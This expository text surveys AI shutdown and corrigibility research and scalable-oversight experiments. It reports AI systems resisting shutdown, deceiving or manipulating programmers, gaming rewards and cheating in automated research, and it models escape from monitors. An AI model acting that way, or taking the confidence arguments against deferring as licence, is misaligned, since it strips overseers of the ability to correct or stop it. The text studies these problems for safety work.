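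The machine's uncertainty matters only if it can learn more. Russell notes that a machine that will receive no more evidence could average over all possible preferences and treat the average as a fixed objective. It would then behave like any machine of the standard kind. An off switch is one way the machine can still receive evidence.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The machine is considering one action, worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It has three options:

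- **Act** at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then permits it, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

The machine has only a probability distribution for U. The person knows U and permits the action only if U is positive. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0) for short. In every possible case this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true on average:

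E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the better of the other two options. So a machine that maximises the person's payoff never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

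The result depends on the person knowing something about the action's value. If the switch instead operated at random, letting the action through with probability q regardless of its value, deferring would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

If an action's utility U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting without deferring has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a person who never errs has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then has an expected utility of 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is greater than 4 only when e is below one third.

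The payoffs stay the same in the next table, but the machine becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

A machine that is 99% confident its action is good has no reason to defer to an overseer who errs about one time in fifty. Errors at rate e lose 10.1e, of which 9.9e comes from good actions the person wrongly stops and only 0.2e from bad actions the person lets through. The machine would still have no reason to defer to an overseer who let no bad action through but stopped one good action in forty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely certain machine has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

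"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. An adult overseeing a superintelligence may be in the toddler's position. A machine that knows more than its overseer will often be rightly confident, while the overseer's error rate will tend to rise as the work gets harder to follow. Both changes weaken the machine's reason to defer. Experiments can measure how often weaker overseers err.

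A machine that resists under these conditions benefits the person if its confidence is justified. But suppose the machine is 99% confident when the right figure is 80%, and its overseer errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that deferring is worth about 9.4 and acting is worth 9.7, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 4, and deferring would have been worth 7.4. The switch fails in the case people installed it for, and from outside this machine looks the same as one whose confidence is justified.

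Overconfident machines are hard to correct, but designers can't fix this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly assumed bell-shaped beliefs and a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the machine estimate the person's preferences from the messages it receives, as a learning system would in practice. If the person is fallible, a machine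 whose estimates include no uncertainty will disable its switch.

### Objections to the assistance game

The off-switch result assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the person. A machine with some other goal gains nothing from learning what the person prefers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a machine to try to serve the person is a difficult open problem.

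A machine that is trying to serve people may still start with a wrong prior. If it gives their true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability. A broad prior that excludes almost nothing helps with mistakes about what people want, but the machine also needs a rule for turning human behaviour into evidence, and that rule may be wrong too. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can always stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them, because the drugs do satisfy people by its definition.

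The machine may also stop deferring. It defers because it expects to learn from the person, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, study the question using those sources and then decide for itself.

Then there is the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

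| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code she has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so this plan is worth 1 on average. In the best plan, the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals. When it asks, she knows she has the 2.0 code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

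The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that if the machine can pass on everything it observes, always deferring is again as good as any other plan. But they also construct cases with a limited channel in which allowing the machine one more message makes it defer less. Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions, showing her the full version number instead of its first digit raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant defer less often. Garber and colleagues leave open how common such cases are outside constructed examples. The simpler half of their result is more worrying for superintelligence, because in this model a machine that already knows everything the person knows loses nothing by never deferring.

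Human preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, and warns that it might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A machine could count only the preferences people had before it influenced them, but that would hold them to preferences they have since outgrown, and everyone's adult preferences came from somebody's influence. People also act against their own preferences. If a machine assumed that every chess move was deliberate, it would infer that the loser wanted to lose, so machines need a theory of how people make mistakes. Russell reasonably counts these as open research problems, but the theorem about deference doesn't cover them yet.

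Assistance games can include several people, but the designers must first choose a rule for combining their preferences, which is a political choice. An action might be worth +10 to one person and −20 to another, and the game doesn't specify how to compare the two. Russell lists further difficulties, such as the preferences of evil people and the wish to be better off than one's neighbours. The designers must also decide who can press the switch. If any one of 100 people can press it, and each wrongly does so 2% of the time, independently of the others, someone will stop a good action 87% of the time. Requiring a majority would reduce false alarms but leave a minority unable to stop something that harms only them.

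### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues took a different approach from the assistance game, seeking an agent that accepts correction even if its designers have given it the wrong goal. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. Most goals give an agent reasons to do the opposite, because it will achieve less of its present goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one.

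Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button, for which they set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't try to cause the press.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The natural design rewards the agent for its normal work while the button stays unpressed, and for shutting down once someone presses it. But the agent has an incentive to prevent a press if the shutdown reward is too small, and to misbehave until someone presses the button if it is too large. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the agent expects a press with probability 0.5. Deceiving the programmers would cut that probability to 0.1 but leave the agent with only 9 units of work. If shutting down earns 3, the expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 for honesty and 0.9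 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 for deception. If shutting down earns 20, honesty yields 15, but provoking the programmers until a press is 90% likely yields 18.9, even if this also reduces the work to 9.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to balance the two. His scenario has a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it somehow didn't care whether they went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designers add a correction to the shutdown reward, which for each action a equals

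E[normal reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a].

After the correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, honesty now yields 10 and either kind of manipulation yields 9, so the agent has no reason to manipulate. The correction also adjusts as the agent's prospects change. With a fixed reward, an agent that had just won the lottery would have a new reason to avoid shutdown.

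Soares and colleagues then show that an indifferent agent fails the fourth requirement completely, because it behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose it is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command.

The second defect is that the agent acts as if pressing its shutdown button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The agent considers only the case where the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, that means the coin landed heads, so it values building the arm at 10. An agent without access to its button might commit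 itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

"Corrigibility" argues that penalties for deception don't help much, because an agent with a reason to deceive will look for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover. The paper compares such penalties to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. Even defining shutdown is difficult. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it abandoned its machinery at once, but it could need to keep running for days to dismantle its work safely.

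Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, responded by requiring more of the agent. It must obey a shutdown request, keep the person informed enough to make one when it would help, and make sure that shutting down does no harm. The second requirement matters because an obedient agent can still leave its overseer unaware that anything is wrong. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, took the opposite approach and proposed giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent would manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. However, the threats would come when the AI could do harm but could not yet reach the button itself.

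### Thornley's theorems

These difficulties may not depend on the particular designs. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, however its makers built it.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The conditions are mostly ordinary consistency requirements, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The agent must also think at least one step ahead and have no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

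The second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent not to care whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run is short if someone presses the button and long otherwise, and either run can yield zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to a short run with three, because it prefers four facts to three. The same reasoning leaves at most 6 of the 36 pairs without a preference. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to prevent or cause the press.

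The third theorem concerns agents that will sometimes accept less now for more later, as almost any useful agent must. In some cases, these agents will give up something now to manipulate the button later, and more patient agents will give up more.

An agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so Thornley uses the theorems to identify which conditions an agent could break. Developers might train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could ever be confident the dislike was strong enough and covered every form of tampering. A more promising approach is to break completeness, the condition that the agent can rank any two options or regard them as exactly equal. People often break it. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds $100 to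 the salary. If they had regarded the two careers as exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law.

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would still prefer a long run with five facts to a long run with four. It would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, even one with many more facts. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button lengthens the game. They trained the agents to choose at random between long and short games and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both counts.

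Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how much reward the trained agent may give up. If a short game offers one coin and a long one a thousand, the agent still picks the short game half the time. This is a real drawback, because some useful work requires an agent to keep itself running, as when a robot recharges its battery. But part of the loss is intended, because an agent that would lengthen its run for a large enough prize would also resist shutdown for one.

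Thorstad also doubts that the theorems suggest shutdown will be hard in the cases that matter most, where an agent is about to cause a catastrophe and people urgently ask it to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop when asked, partly because the request is evidence that something is wrong. This reply relies on the main assumption of the off-switch game, that the agent cares what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough to avoid killing everyone. That may be true, but control also means being able to stop a machine over ordinary mistakes, where the agent has more reason to think the person asking is wrong.

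Other recent work supports looking beyond a single score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of problems. In these problems the agent can shut down and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its own reward and earn more than twice the most any honest step could, so a simple maximiser would tamper. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method for converting any goal into one that accepts updates, so that designers wouldn't first have to get the machine to care about human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person sends both preferences about outcomes and an instruction about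 shutdown. It requires the two to be independent, so that a strong wish to see the job finished doesn't weaken an order to stop.

### Why nobody can write a perfect safety checker

If an agent might not accept correction, people could instead check in advance whether it will do harm, and run it only if it won't. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no general procedure can make this check. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program.

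1. Suppose there were a procedure that always finished and correctly determined whether any given program, run on any given input, would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
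4. So the harm checker could be used to determine whether T stops on I, for every T and every I. Turing proved this impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist.

A superintelligence could presumably run any program, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no procedure can both block it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. It is still easy to prove that some programs stop, such as one that prints the date and then ends. Engineers can also use a cautious checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. The definition of containment forbids those rejections, but a careful operator could accept them. Russell notes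 that companies routinely verify chip designs this way before production.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that now counts against their argument. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size in a very simple language. Finding busy beavers is undecidable in general, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and confirmed the existing champion with a computer-checked proof, so people have now solved every case of that size without a general method.

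They answer the point about restricted systems by arguing that formal proofs work for things like train scheduling, while a superintelligence meant to fight epidemics or poverty would take the whole state of the world as its input. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. People could also restrict the part they need to rely on. Engineers running a power grid might prove that a breaker trips above a certain load whatever commands the AI sends, without proving anything about the AI. Russell's call for systems that are safe by construction builds on proofs of this sort. The harder obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of what to prevent, which exists for a load limit but not for "harm to people".

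### From models to trained systems

In the off-switch game, designers give the machine a prior and a goal it shares with the person. Developers of large AI models don't write either into the system. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and any resulting preferences aren't written down where an engineer could read them. The theorem about deference therefore describes one way of building machines, and we can't assume it applies to a chatbot. Thornley's theorems are more general, but someone would still have to check whether a given system meets their conditions.

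Some theorists have tried to close this gap by modelling training. Thorstad describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assumed that training fixes an agent's goals only for situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with good performance in training is equally likely. They considered an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move on to several other states. For every goal that favours shutting down, they could swap two rewards to make an equally likely goal that favours carrying on. With enough other states available, nearly all the possible goals favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that what a model learns in training also affects how it acts in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence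 and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems of this type, arguing that we can't learn much about how an agent with one particular goal will act by counting how many possible goals would favour some behaviour.

The objection seems right, so these theorems cannot be used to estimate how likely real systems are to resist shutdown. Experiments also reveal influences that none of the mathematical models of corrigibility includes, such as how clearly an instruction is worded. In one experiment Thorstad describes, thirteen AI models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly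 how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

Mathematical models are better at refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Garber and colleagues needed only four payoffs to show that shared goals and a rational overseer don't guarantee deference. Models can also suggest experiments. If a trained system behaves anything like the machine in the off-switch game, it should accept correction less readily as its confidence rises, and less readily still after its overseer has wrongly stopped it a few times. Experimenters can test this by varying the system's confidence and how often it is wrongly stopped.

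## Experiments in which weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems

In the off-switch game, a machine's reason to defer depends on how often its overseer errs, and experimenters can measure that error rate. No superintelligence exists to test people against, so experimenters study a smaller gap in ability by pairing a weak supervisor with a stronger system. They set a task whose answers they know but the supervisor doesn't, then compare the supervisor's judgments with those answers. The supervisor may be a smaller AI model, a person without expertise, or a judge who can't see a text that the stronger system can.

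These experiments test scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems. An early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had people answer hard questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So people can get good information from an adviser they don't fully trust, at least when they can catch some of its mistakes.

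### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Developers steer today's chatbots largely by having people rate the answers and training the model to earn high ratings. This stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with a small model in the place of the human raters. They proceeded in four steps:

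1. Train a small model, the teacher, on true answers.
2. Have it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on true answers, to see how well it can do.

They then computed the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (large model's best score − teacher's score).

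Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% when trained on the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. If it copied the teacher exactly, including the mistakes, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Nearly all the students outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned the relevant ideas from its initial training text, so the teacher's labels only need to indicate which ideas to use. The size of the effect varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the figure could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero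 with the smallest teachers. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This task is also the most relevant, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues improved on this by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the labels contradicted them. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In another variant, the small model taught a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. This helped with chess, but only slightly with language tasks and not at all with preferences.

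When students were much stronger than their teachers, they often got better at first and then worse, as they began to learn the teachers' mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true answers, which supervisors of a superintelligence wouldn't have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also shows mathematically that the teacher's quality and too much training on its labels limit how well the student does.

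A high PGR does not guarantee safety. In the example above, a student that recovered 80% of the gap would still be wrong 16% of the time. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may make the method look better than it is. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human judgments might learn to reproduce those judgments, including the errors. The large models of 2023 had no comparable training in imitating small ones.

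### Debate before a less informed judge

Developers can also try to improve a weak supervisor's labels. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge could pick the right side without being able to work out the answer alone.

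Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, the debaters made their cases and quoted passages, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

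| Help given to the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With debate, human judges erred 12% of the time. Under the payoffs used for the off-switch game above, that is accurate enough for a machine that is 90% confident to defer, but not for one that is 99% confident. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This increased the judges' accuracy because it helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. Making a lone consultant more persuasive reduced the judges' accuracy.

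It was unclear, though, whether debate had helped the judges reason or only given them passages from a story they couldn't read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could read the source article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, though showing the judge the article worked better still. When everyone had the same information, as in the mathematics, logic and science questions, debate helped a weaker judge little or not at all.

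Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy method to beat, because the adviser argues for a wrong answer half the time. So they also let the adviser choose its answer. Judges who heard only the adviser were equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent also argued, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

### When criticism helps

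By 2026 experimenters could explain some of these mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of that model then criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model judged the solution. The judge could see the whole problem, as in the tasks where debate had failed in 2024. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

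According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Where debate didn't help, judges checked less once a critic had joined in. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding qualifies the 2024 result, since debate can evidently help a judge who has all the information. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, so the method needs less computation.

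*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, it helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly less accurate.

Most of these experiments used AI models as stand-ins for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that substitution. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant did not improve it. AI judges did not improve comparably in most settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, and Claude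 Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

That is encouraging for keeping people in the process, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from chance. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised the score to 65.3%. Debate also relies on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. This fits what Khan and colleagues saw with lone consultants, and is another reason to include an opponent.

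### Debate as a way of training

Irving and his co-authors intended debate mainly for training models, but most experiments up to 2024 only had already trained models argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with rewards from a weaker AI judge that never saw the true answers. In the ordinary version, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem called reward hacking.

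In the debate version, a copy of the model acted as a critic, earning rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge then stayed about as discerning as at the start for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers without true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

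This changes how to read the disappointing results of 2024, because an opponent who adds little to a single judgment may still be valuable over thousands of training steps, during which the model would otherwise find the judge's weaknesses. But the critic can exploit those weaknesses too. When Kenton and colleagues let critics write as much as they liked, the critics won almost every time because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. The team thinks training by debate will probably corrupt the judge unless developers restrain the players.

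### Ratings for overseers and the overseen

All these results concern particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as the gap grows. They borrowed the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. In each of four games, an overseer they call the Guard plays against a system they call Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. Every model gets two ratings per game, G for its play as a Guard and H for its play as Houdini, because a model may be better at catching than at hiding. The Guard's chance of winning is

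1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's, a 24% chance when Houdini is ahead by 200 points, and a 9% chance when Houdini is ahead by 400.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from a public site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the system has mastered the game. Comparing the slopes of the Guard's and Houdini's lines shows which role gains more from extra general ability. The last column below gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general Elo points above the original overseer.

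| Game | Task of the overseer | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

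Success generally falls further as the gap widens. In Debate, it levels off near 50%, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. A success rate of 51.7% there means that oversight has nearly stopped working. The other games have no such floor, because someone playing at random almost never wins them.

These percentages depend on simple games and on models that the experimenters had told to act as adversaries. In Backdoor Code, for instance, more capable Houdinis were better at writing a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding a working one. The slopes are more informative than the percentages because they show that extra intelligence can favour either side, depending on the task.

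### Chains of overseers

If a model is too weak to oversee a much stronger one directly, people could try to proceed in small steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next once people had reason to trust it, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success to estimate the chance that the whole process works.

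Suppose the target system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability. In this game, a Guard (the overseer) has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini (the system being overseen) of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the first overseer oversees the target directly, Houdini is 400 points ahead. If the gap is divided into four steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step.

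| Number of steps | Size of each step | Chance of success per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. Beyond four steps, the added risk outweighs the gain, so even the best possible chain in this game fails two times out of three. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally able Houdini, a single step is the best plan.

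Even reliable steps can add up to a considerable risk. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). For all ten to succeed 99% of the time, each must succeed 99.9% of the time. If developers have to repeat the process for every new generation of systems, the risk accumulates as a constant yearly risk does. Engels and colleagues measure this by a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half. It is 69 rounds if each round carries a 1% chance of permanently losing control.

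As with the two barriers around recombinant bacteria, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, and Engels and colleagues note that real steps may affect one another for better or worse. The calculation also leaves out repairs. If people could notice that a step had failed and redo it, a chain would be much safer than calculated, so the failures that matter most are the ones nobody notices.

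### AI systems as alignment researchers

Some developers plan to have AI systems research how to make their successors safe, which would create a chain of this kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test about chat preferences. Within five more days the agents recovered 97%, for about $18,000.

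Chat preferences had been the hardest task in 2023, so this result shows that weak supervision need not work badly there. But the result depended heavily on the setting. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

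In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. For seven of them, they also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because only they could learn from repeated trials and because the AI score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

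In one test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training of the released Opus 4.8. The two models were only two points apart on the index of general capability that Chen and colleagues used, with Sonnet 5 at 156 and Opus 4.8 at 158.

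Chen and colleagues also checked the agents for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. That is a minimum, because the checker was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the agents. A later version of the paper dropped the word "reliably" from its title, which is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

The new title allows for an objection that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) had raised in May. Its four authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Deciding whether a new model is safe means judging how far test results apply to situations nobody can test, and weighing many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. People do this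 badly and have no correct answers to check their judgments against. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

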